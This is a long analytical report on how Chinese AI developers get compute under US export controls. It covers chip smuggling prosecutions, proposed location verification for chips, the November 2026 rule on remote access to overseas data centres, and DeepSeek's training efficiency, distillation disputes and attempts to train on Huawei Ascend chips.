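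No prosecutor has announced charges against Megaspeed. According to a joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents inspected the company together with the Singaporean police. The Justice Department has led a criminal investigation since then. Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying restrictions on the company despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

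Singapore is separately prosecuting five people and six companies in a case that centres on alleged lies to server suppliers about who would use the servers. The latest defendant, Shi Bingzhe, received 41 charges on 12 November 2026 (Tan, 2026, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*). Prosecutors say that two companies connected with him bought 917 servers, worth more than $100 million, in 41 transactions. The authorities do not claim that every server contained Nvidia chips (Fakti.bg, *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*). Convictions for lying to suppliers would not necessarily show where the chips went. Investigators have traced the servers to Malaysia, and in one defendant's case to a third place that the charges do not identify.

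Epoch AI counts two parts of this case, involving about 10,000 and 5,600 chips, separately from Megaspeed. The Wall Street Journal has since reported that one of the accused, Li Ming, also took part in Megaspeed's major decisions. If so, the trade may depend on fewer people than the list of cases suggests.

The US Department of Justice counts 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. In October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, over the alleged export of more than $300 million of servers to China (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*). Epoch AI's estimate ends in 2025, before this arrest, and the case could change it in either direction. The case adds to the known total, which would raise the estimate, but it also suggests that investigators eventually find a larger share of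 the trade, which would lower it.

### What a Chinese developer could buy

The total is large enough for several frontier training runs, but the chips went to many buyers. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. A developer with 2,000 H100s would need about 13 months to repeat the GPT-4 training run, which 25,000 H100s could finish in one month. The largest individual broker sale on Epoch AI's list was 4,800 chips. A developer could combine many orders, but it would have to deal with several brokers and make different chip models work together.

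Large orders also attract attention. One broker arranged a $120 million purchase of 2,400 chips for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances, which was big enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia. Small orders are safer for the seller but less useful for training.

Smuggled chips are also more expensive. The $120 million order comes to $50,000 a chip, and Epoch AI reports that resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At $50,000 each, 100,000 H100s would cost $5 billion. A start-up might not be able to raise that much for chips that could stop arriving at any time, but the Chinese government could probably afford it, since it is less than the estimated cost of Horinger.

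ChinaTalk also notes that Nvidia wouldn't service a cluster of smuggled chips, and that it is unclear how well other engineers could repair one. Broken chips alone are probably a manageable problem. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which had to replace about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a cluster of 25,000 would need about 110 spares a year. But smuggled servers may fail more often after rough handling, and the rate doesn't cover network or software faults.

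### State direction or toleration

The public evidence does not show that the Chinese government ordered or paid for the smuggling. Jay Clayton, the US attorney in the Supermicro case, attributed it to a wish "to drive sales and generate revenues" (Department of Justice). The buyers that reporters have identified are companies. By contrast, US officials in the 1980s described a Soviet programme with an annual budget and specific orders to the KGB.

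This absence is limited evidence, because US courts mostly reach the people who sell the chips, and those sellers may not know the final customer. A Chinese state laboratory could buy from the same brokers as other buyers without appearing in any indictment. CNN has reported that US officials disagree about whether Chinese intelligence recruited a Megaspeed executive, and investigators had reached no conclusion by mid-November 2026, according to MeriTalk. China's foreign ministry calls the espionage claims unfounded (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026)). Even if the claims were true, they would not show that Beijing directed the chip trade.

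There is much better evidence that Beijing tolerates the smuggling. Selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, and dozens of vendors have offered them on public online marketplaces. Beijing could probably make smuggling much harder, since it restricted imports of the H20 in 2025 after the United States had again allowed its sale to China.

If the Chinese government took over the smuggling, it could pay the premium, combine orders, and train its own repair teams. It could also offer a larger reward for obtaining the chips, but the main bottleneck would remain, because someone outside China would still have to deceive the same suppliers and inspectors to get them.

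### Checking where the chips are

Investigators have mostly reconstructed these schemes from shipping and payment records, months or years later. It would be more direct to make the chips report their location. Each advanced AI chip already contains a unique cryptographic key that it can use to prove its identity. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server measures how long the exchange takes.

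A server can check how far away a chip is by timing the chip's reply to a message. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so every kilometre between the server and the chip adds 10 microseconds to the round trip. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may just be busy. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have tested a basic version on the H100, and Nvidia is developing one that will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips.

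The precision of a location check depends on how much delay the checker accepts. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate that each extra millisecond lets a cheat hide a chip about 100 kilometres farther from an approved location that relays its replies. They propose building a 5G radio into the chip package, along with a lock that stops the chip when checks fail. In their simulations of one device on an otherwise empty network, honest replies varied by only 2.6 milliseconds, or about 260 kilometres. That could distinguish Malaysia from China, but not necessarily the two sides of China's border with Vietnam. They have not built the system, and it would require new hardware, so it could not protect chips already in use.

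Nvidia's current product is opt-in software that the data centre's operator can disable or remove. Delay-based checks do not work while a chip is switched off in a warehouse or on a ship, which is when much of the alleged diversion took place. To detect this, the checker would have to notice that chips had never come online, which requires a register of who owns them and where they should be.

Inspectors can visit instead, but they can be fooled. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say that Sun and another broker filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to satisfy a Commerce Department inspection of equipment that had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking that the machines run, and also picking chips at random and requiring the owner to send them to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. They also point out that a state can evade inspections of declared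 sites altogether, as Iraq did in the late 1980s, when international nuclear inspectors missed its secret weapons programme partly because they concentrated on those sites.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of verification for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could track the chips. Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

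How much the Act would change depends on what the Commerce Department requires. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that location signals are only one of several permitted methods. Rehman has no legal background but quotes the committee's text. Periodic audits would also count, and an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them. Commerce would have up to a year after the Act became law to impose a requirement.

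In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to put the Act into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). If the Act becomes law, it could expose a reseller like Megaspeed sooner and let Nvidia stop supplying it. It would do much less about chips already in China, because their owners have no reason to install tracking software.

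## Renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad

A Chinese company can train a model on Nvidia chips without bringing them into China by renting them in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia. It sends its training data there over the internet and downloads the finished model. This appeared to be legal until 19 November 2026, so companies could do it without smuggling chips or deceiving suppliers. A US rule that took effect on that date requires a licence for such rentals above a fairly low threshold.

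### Why renting appeared to be legal

US export controls cover goods, software and technology, and a company that rents a chip remotely receives none of these. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that computing services fell outside its rules because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

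BIS came closer to restricting the practice in October 2023, when it barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau. A Malaysian operator that buys chips for a Chinese tenant is arguably buying them for that entity, but BIS did not say whether the phrase covered rented computing power. National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips in these years. Import figures don't show how many of the chips stayed in those countries, and Megaspeed's missing chips suggest that some may not have.

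Renting was also cheaper than buying smuggled chips. Sastry and colleagues calculated that renting enough H100s to repeat GPT-4's training run in a month would cost roughly $100 million. Buying the same 25,000 chips from smugglers at $50,000 each would cost $1.25 billion. The buyer would keep the chips, but would have to house and repair them without Nvidia's help.

### Who rented, and how much

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company, had access to roughly 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the total is about 5,750 H100s, more than the largest single broker sale on Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases.

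The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports that the backers of a Malaysian data centre wanted to borrow $480 million for Nvidia chips, and that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was to be the customer. The loan would buy about 27,000 H100e at roughly $17,700 each, the price implied by Epoch AI's conversion of the Supermicro servers. Alibaba rented capacity in Malaysia from Megaspeed. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says Alibaba and the start-up Moonshot are the developers that rely most on overseas Nvidia chips. Others train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware.

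The best-known estimate of how much computing capacity Chinese companies rent abroad comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. In October 2026 it projected that this capacity would grow from about 1 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reports that the 2.8 million would have been nearly a third of China's advanced compute, and that smuggled chips would have supplied another 7%. Those shares imply a total of around 9 million H100e, including about 600,000 from smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips already supplied slightly more than that at the end of 2025, so the two groups either disagree about smuggling or count it differently.

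Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. Her estimate is for the present, while IFP's similar figure is a forecast for the end of 2027, so hers does not confirm it. The two are also a little hard to reconcile. If IFP's 1 million H100e were 30% of the total at the end of 2026, about 2.3 million would be inside China. Epoch AI's figures imply that China already had about 2 million a year earlier, which would leave very little growth for 2026. Either the current share is somewhat below 30%, or Hutong counts more overseas capacity than IFP does.

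These shares probably understate how much the rented chips matter for training. The rented chips are mostly recent Nvidia models with fast links between chips, while the Chinese total includes Ascend chips, whose peak speed overstates their usefulness in a large training run.

### The rule of November 2026

The US rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) restricts the supply of chips to data centres that serve Chinese companies. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or moves them within or between foreign countries, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP (total processing performance) to companies based in Macau or any country under a US arms embargo, including China. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in China, so a Chinese company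 can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

The threshold equals about 758 H100s. At 35% utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they could complete a training run of:

758 chips × 990 trillion operations a second × 0.35 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about a ninth of what GPT-4 needed. The same assumptions give the following results for the larger clusters:

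| Rented capacity | H100e | FLOP in 100 days | Compared with GPT-4's training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence threshold | 758 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.11 times |
| INF Tech's chips in Indonesia | 5,750 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 0.9 times |
| Malaysian data centre for ByteDance, if the loan pays for all its chips | 27,000 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 4 times |

BIS limits how much processing power a tenant can use at once, but not for how long. A tenant just below the threshold could repeat GPT-4's training run in about two years and five months, but the model would be badly out of date by then. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, because the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

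A tenant might try to split its order among many data centres. BIS therefore adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Ten unconnected sites with 700 H100s each would stay under the limit, but a developer would have to connect them to use all 7,000 chips for one training run. Splitting is more useful for inference, because each site can hold its own copy of a model and serve its own users. But BIS might still count the sites as linked if software moves users from a busy site to a quiet one.

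It is also unclear whose use counts towards the limit. WilmerHale's account suggests that BIS adds up the use of all Chinese customers at a site, whereas National Law Review (2026) refers to the capacity provided to a single company. On the first reading, eight Chinese start-ups renting 100 H100s each would put the data centre operator over the limit.

BIS can regulate chips that are already installed. If a data centre in Thailand switches a cluster from local customers to a Chinese customer, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the operator did not import the chips. American companies' data centres abroad are not exempt. Exporters have to find out who their customers' customers are, and WilmerHale reads the rule as creating a presumption that an exporter knows of a violation if the data centre can't or won't supply that information.

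This control makes much more use than the older ones did of the fact that whoever holds a chip can cut off its user. US officials can't reach a smuggled server in Shenzhen, but the operator of a rented one knows who is paying for it and wants to keep buying Nvidia chips, so it has a reason to comply.

### Exemptions and added countries

The licence requirement has an exception for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user. To qualify, a system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for such work, and the exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS. ByteDance could presumably go on using overseas chips to rank TikTok videos, but it couldn't also train a language model on them. Compliance would be hard to check because both jobs can run on the same hardware.

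Chinese companies can also still rent chips in the United States, The Business Times reports. The BIS rule is meant to deny them compute, but it regulates exports and later transfers abroad, and a chip in Texas has never been exported. The US government can also watch and shut off a cluster more easily on American soil, so a Chinese developer that moved its training there would be even more exposed to Washington than it was in Malaysia.

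Besides controlling rentals, BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved companies. BIS also threatens import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system for countries that tolerate evasion.

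Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. BIS guidance of 1 December gave the deadline as 17 February 2027 and promised to consider each request on its merits. Shipments already on their way on 19 November may go ahead under the old rules if they arrive by 21 December, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

### The dispute over BIS's authority

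Not everyone agrees that BIS has the authority to do this. Congress gave it power over exports, and WilmerHale thinks it is unclear whether that power extends to a Malaysian company providing a service to a Chinese one. BIS seems to have shared that doubt, because it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let the government restrict foreign adversaries' access to chips through cloud computing. The bill has had some bipartisan support but has not become law, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless the outgoing Congress passes it.

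According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that agencies within the government were also split.

BIS also now maintains that some of the old arrangements were always illegal. In its view, the 2023 phrase "for an entity" already covered chips in a third country if a Chinese company bought them or was the main remote user, with more than half of the data centre's compute. It suggests that companies that broke this requirement report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. An operator facing a penalty for a contract signed in 2024 could quote BIS's earlier advice in its defence.

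The legal weakness may matter less than it seems. BIS warns that existing operators who continue without a licence will "face future export restrictions", and its power over exports is not in doubt. A data centre company that won in court could still lose its supply of Nvidia chips, so most operators will probably comply or apply for a licence. A court challenge is more likely to come from a large company or a trade association than from a single operator in Johor.

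### The first two weeks

Lenders and suppliers reacted before BIS had taken any known enforcement action. Bankers paused work on the $480 million loan for the data centre that would serve ByteDance. A data centre repays its loan from its tenants' rent, and this one might not be allowed to serve its tenant. Dechert warns that licensing limits can also reduce the value of the collateral. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, said at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026), a Ukrainian news item that relays the Financial Times, attributes the suspensions to an instruction from Nvidia covering four countries in the region.

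The big Chinese companies told investors to expect delays. On 18 November Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule of Tencent's next models. The next day Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity. A listed company has little to gain from telling shareholders that its main AI product will be late, even though companies have reasons to exaggerate a threat from regulation.

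Tencent is considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia chips to Chinese suppliers, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on unnamed sources. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. However, the sources also say that Chinese chipmakers can't meet the demand and that total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers will probably slow. This complicates the claim that controls simply redirect money to China's own chip industry, because some of the money goes unspent for lack of suitable chips.

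Chips that Chinese companies design and foreign foundries make were supposed to fill part of the gap, but the same rule narrows that option. Reuters reports that TSMC suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and steered them towards much older manufacturing processes.

Start-ups are in a weaker position than Tencent or Alibaba because they own fewer chips. Moonshot prefers to rent abroad, and a person familiar with its operations told Reuters that losing all overseas access could lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to a year or more. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, but that K4 might now not appear until mid-2027. Moonshot has stepped up its search for capacity in Europe. Renting there would avoid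 the new licences for Southeast Asia, but the control on renting applies worldwide, so a European operator would need a licence above the same threshold.

The delay at Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, is weaker evidence. The company had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. One of Reuters' sources blames the delay partly on American companies' defences against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). The new rule could push the release into 2027, but the model was already late. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that losing rented chips hurts pretraining, the long first run that gives a model its basic abilities, and so delays new flagship models. Blocking distillation, he said, hurts post-training, which then refines the model's behaviour, and so delays smaller updates.

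The size of these effects won't be clear for months. Existing data centres can apply for licences until February, and BIS might grant many or almost none. Chinese companies are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule before they decide how much spending to move. Nobody yet knows how many tenants will hide behind front companies with no visible Chinese owner, or how hard data centre operators will look for them. Moonshot's forecast of a twelve-month cycle assumes it loses every overseas chip, and a partial loss would slow it less.

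### Beijing's response

China's foreign ministry promised "necessary measures" on 17 November, the day after BIS released the rule. The commerce ministry asked for talks and threatened countermeasures only if the United States insisted on going ahead, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

Critical minerals gave Beijing bargaining power. The two governments had a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept supplying these minerals to the United States. China had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in November 2025, and the ban would return if Beijing let the suspension expire on 27 November 2026. The timing was awkward because Xi Jinping was about to host Donald Trump at a summit in Shenzhen. Brian Wong, of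 the University of Hong Kong, expected China to retaliate in a limited way and keep the trade truce.

Only a state can give this kind of help, because a company like Moonshot can't threaten another country's supply of gallium. The understanding over minerals may have kept the overseas data centres open to Moonshot for an extra year, but it did not prevent the new rule. Beijing has also been less eager for Nvidia chips than Chinese companies are, since it was limiting their purchases of licensed H200s at the same time. One scholar who advises the Chinese government told The Straits Times that he and others would rather treat the new curbs as "a window period to grow ourselves", though that is harder for a start-up that needs to finish a model.

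### Why rented chips suit companies better than states

While it lasted, renting was close to ideal for a company because it supplied better chips than Chinese factories could, at a normal price and with full technical support. The company risked losing access, but a business can accept that risk if its next model earns enough before then.

Renting is riskier for a government that wants AI for its own security. In a crisis, when China might need the chips most, the United States could end access through a supplier or the country hosting the data centre. Military developers would also have to send sensitive data to a foreign data centre whose operator must now answer American questions about its customers. Spending more wouldn't solve this, because even if the Chinese government built and owned a data centre in Malaysia, it would still need an American licence for the chips inside.

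The state still gained something lasting from the arrangement. A developer that has downloaded a trained model keeps it after losing access to the data centre, and engineers who have run a large training job on rented Blackwells keep what they learned. An overseas cluster can therefore help China catch up, even if it is an unreliable way to keep up. The developers now have to train their next models on the chips they can still get.

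## DeepSeek and training with fewer or weaker chips

A developer with too few good chips can find ways to train with fewer, or switch to chips that the United States does not control. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up that grew out of Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, has tried both. In 2024 it trained its V3 model on a small cluster of Nvidia chips with slowed chip-to-chip links. It later tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips and reportedly failed.

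### The compute behind V3

DeepSeek published the main figures for V3 in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The company trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 modified for China. The full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on that cluster. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, which is a word or part of a word. Its training data contained 14.8 trillion tokens.

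Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. V3 therefore needed about:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with each other, though *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people doubt them. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, so the 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining could have supplied at most 9.5 × 10²⁴ 16-bit operations. The run needed 35% of that, close to the 30% that Sastry and colleagues assumed for GPT-4. DeepSeek would not have needed undisclosed chips to finish in two months.

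*Rethinking LLM Advancement* also compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better but took 30.84 million H100 hours to train, 11 times as many as V3 took on its chips. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, also 11 times as many as V3, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. Almost all of the saving therefore came from using fewer parameters per token. DeepSeek's work on communication between chips instead let them do about as much useful work per hour as Meta's, despite their slower links.

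### Working around slow links

V3 uses so few parameters at a time because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, plus one that every token uses. A router picks eight of the 256 for each token. This lets the model store a lot of knowledge across all its experts while running only a few of them for each token.

This design reduces computation but increases communication between chips. The experts are on different chips, so each token has to be sent to its eight experts and back in every such layer. DeepSeek spread V3's experts over 64 chips in eight machines, and found that the chips would have spent about as long communicating as computing. A mixture of experts is therefore a poor match for an H800 by itself, but DeepSeek made it work by limiting the communication and doing most of the rest while the chips were computing.

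In DeepSeek's cluster, a link between two machines carried 50 gigabytes a second, and a link inside a machine carried 160. DeepSeek sent each token to at most four machines. The token crossed the slower link once for each machine, then travelled over the faster internal links to its assigned experts there.

DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe to reduce the time chips spend waiting for the remaining traffic. It feeds data into the model from both ends, so a chip can compute on one piece while another is in transit. On each H800, 20 of the 132 processing units handle only communication. If computing and communicating take equally long, doing both at once can nearly halve the time for a training step. This helps most when links are slow, because chips in a cluster with very fast links already spend less time waiting.

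V3 also does most of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This doubles the chip's peak speed and halves the data sent to the experts for each token. But 8 bits cover a narrow range of values, so a single very large number can make the chip round away many small ones. DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale, so that a very large number affects only its own group. It also found that the H800 added up 8-bit products too imprecisely, with errors of nearly 2% in one test, so it moved the running totals to more precise units after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss, a measure of a model's errors, stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

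*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the paper on V3's successor, calculates that the overlapping needs one gigabyte per second of link speed for every 6.1 trillion operations a second in the expert layers of V4-Pro, the larger V4 model. A link of 50 gigabytes a second could therefore keep up with about 307 trillion operations a second, roughly what an H100 achieves in training at 30% utilisation. Faster links would add little in those layers, though other parts of a training run still depend on them.

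DeepSeek trained V3 using software that made up for much of the H800's slower chip-to-chip links. This suggests that BIS was right in October 2023 to stop relying on link speed in its export controls.

### The costs that $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek calculated a cost of $5.576 million for training V3 by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Many people took this as the cost of developing V3, but it excludes salaries and, as DeepSeek wrote, earlier research and experiments on designs and data. DeepSeek also trained on its own cluster rather than rented chips. At the $50,000 a chip that one smuggling broker charged, 2,048 chips would cost about $100 million.

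The final run also accounts for perhaps a fifth of a programme's total compute, or less, according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026). The rest goes to testing designs and datasets, training smaller models, and post-training. If that share applied to V3, the whole programme would have used at least 14 million chip-hours.

DeepSeek had many more than 2,048 chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in January 2025 that it had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. If the rest were H20s, which compute much more slowly, the total would be equivalent to only about 25,000 H100s. A cluster of about that size could still repeat GPT-4's training run in a month.

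A more recent figure comes from a leaked transcript of Liang's private meeting with investors, which circulated online in July 2026. He reportedly said that DeepSeek had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he equated with about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series (Blackwell) chips. On paper, that is around 10,000 H100e. Bloomberg reported that Liang was frustrated about the leak, which suggests that the transcript is real but does not confirm the number.

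### What distillation can and cannot replace

Developers can also save compute through distillation, which trains a student model using the outputs of a teacher model. In its fullest form, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. A company using a rival's model through an ordinary account mostly sees text, so it trains the student on the teacher's answers or uses the teacher to grade the student's answers.

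DeepSeek openly distils its own models. It transferred reasoning skills from its R1 series to V3. For V4, it trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into a single model.

The dispute is about distilling other companies' models. In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was distilling American models. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed only about 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek. In April, a day before V4 came out, a White House memo accused Chinese entities of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to distil American models, according to crypto.news.

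DeepSeek had responded to an earlier accusation in 2025, in material published with its R1 paper in *Nature*. It acknowledged that its web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not included them on purpose. This reply concerns V3's pretraining and does not address Anthropic's later claim, which depends on account records that outsiders cannot inspect.

Distillation is a cheap source of post-training data, but a developer that relies on it still has to pretrain its own model, which takes a large cluster. If an exchange averaged 5,000 tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 750 million tokens. V4-Pro's pretraining used 33 trillion, about 44,000 times as many. Tom's Hardware lists Claude Opus 4.6 at $25 per million output tokens. At that price, 750 million tokens would cost less than $20,000 and 33 trillion would cost $825 million.

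A small amount of good post-training data can make a big difference. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes training V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, to turn planning problems into mathematical ones. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 examples raised its score on one test from 34% to 49%. With further training on text about such problems, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini by an average of four percentage points across four tests. The team used optimisation software to check synthetic examples in its training data.

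This suggests how a student model could overtake its teacher. Where software can check the answers, the follower can throw out the bad ones and keep training on the rest. But it then needs its own chips to generate and test those answers, and software can't check the answers to most tasks. Distillation also can't supply an ability that the leader's model does not have yet. It probably helps a follower catch up soon after each of the leader's releases, but does much less to put it ahead.

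### The failed R2 run

DeepSeek's efficiency methods left it dependent on Nvidia, if anything more so than before, because its engineers tuned V3's communication between chips with low-level instructions specific to Nvidia hardware. Huawei's Ascend 910C also has no native support for the 8-bit format that DeepSeek uses in training.

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after it released R1 that January. DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on them but ran into persistent technical problems. Huawei sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's office, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend chips for inference. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, these problems were the main reason DeepSeek did not release R2 in May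 as planned.

The R2 attempt tested what a state can do for a company. The government could push DeepSeek towards a domestic supplier, and Huawei could provide its best help, but neither could make the hardware and software reliable in time for R2. Huawei presumably learned from the failure, though.

### What trained V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. Pretraining it on 33 trillion tokens took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much compute as V3's pretraining and half as much as GPT-4's.

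News reports disagree about which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend processors, and Tom's Hardware wrote that V4 avoided the Nvidia supply chain altogether. Quartz (2026) reported only that Huawei said its chips had played a role, and that nobody outside knew what share of the training they had handled. Other reports allege that DeepSeek used thousands of Blackwell chips that smugglers had taken apart abroad and brought into China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called such smuggling "far-fetched", according to eNCA's *Waiting for DeepSeek*.

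Much of the confusion comes from the word "training", which covers both pretraining and the much smaller post-training stage. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham point out that Huawei did not specify which stage used its chips. They write that DeepSeek said it had optimised V4 for Ascend chips, which may mean only that the finished model runs well on them.

The technical evidence suggests that DeepSeek still did most of V4's pretraining on Nvidia chips. In *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek reports testing its overlapping method on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, but it published only the Nvidia version of the code. It also checked new software by comparing the results, bit by bit, with those of hand-written Nvidia programs. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, November 2026) describes that plan as a possible extension of the partnership with Huawei "from inference to full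 model training", which would be odd if DeepSeek had already pretrained V4 on Ascend chips.

DeepSeek could have trained V4 without smuggled Blackwells. At the rate its H800s achieved on V3, 10,000 of them would have finished V4-Pro's pretraining in about 33 days. SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had that many, and Nvidia had sold H800s to China legally. This does not disprove the allegation that DeepSeek used smuggled Blackwells, since newer chips would have sped up the run and the experiments before it.

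The evidence that Ascend chips can serve V4's users is much better. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 16,000 of the chips could process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with V4-Pro, or 11 to 17 trillion if they mostly ran the smaller V4-Flash. They estimate demand from paying users at roughly 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. These are model-based estimates, but they suggest that DeepSeek could move most of its inference to Huawei chips and keep its Nvidia chips for training.

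### Other models trained on Chinese chips

| Model | Claimed work on Chinese chips | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0, by Meituan (June 2026) | All training and deployment | Company statements; an outside estimate finds them feasible |
| Pangu Ultra, by Huawei (2025) | Full training | Huawei's own report |
| Image generator, by Zhipu (January 2026) | Full training | Zhipu's announcement |
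| V4-Pro, adapted by the Shenzhen institute with Huawei (mid-2026) | Post-training only | Paper with detailed timings |

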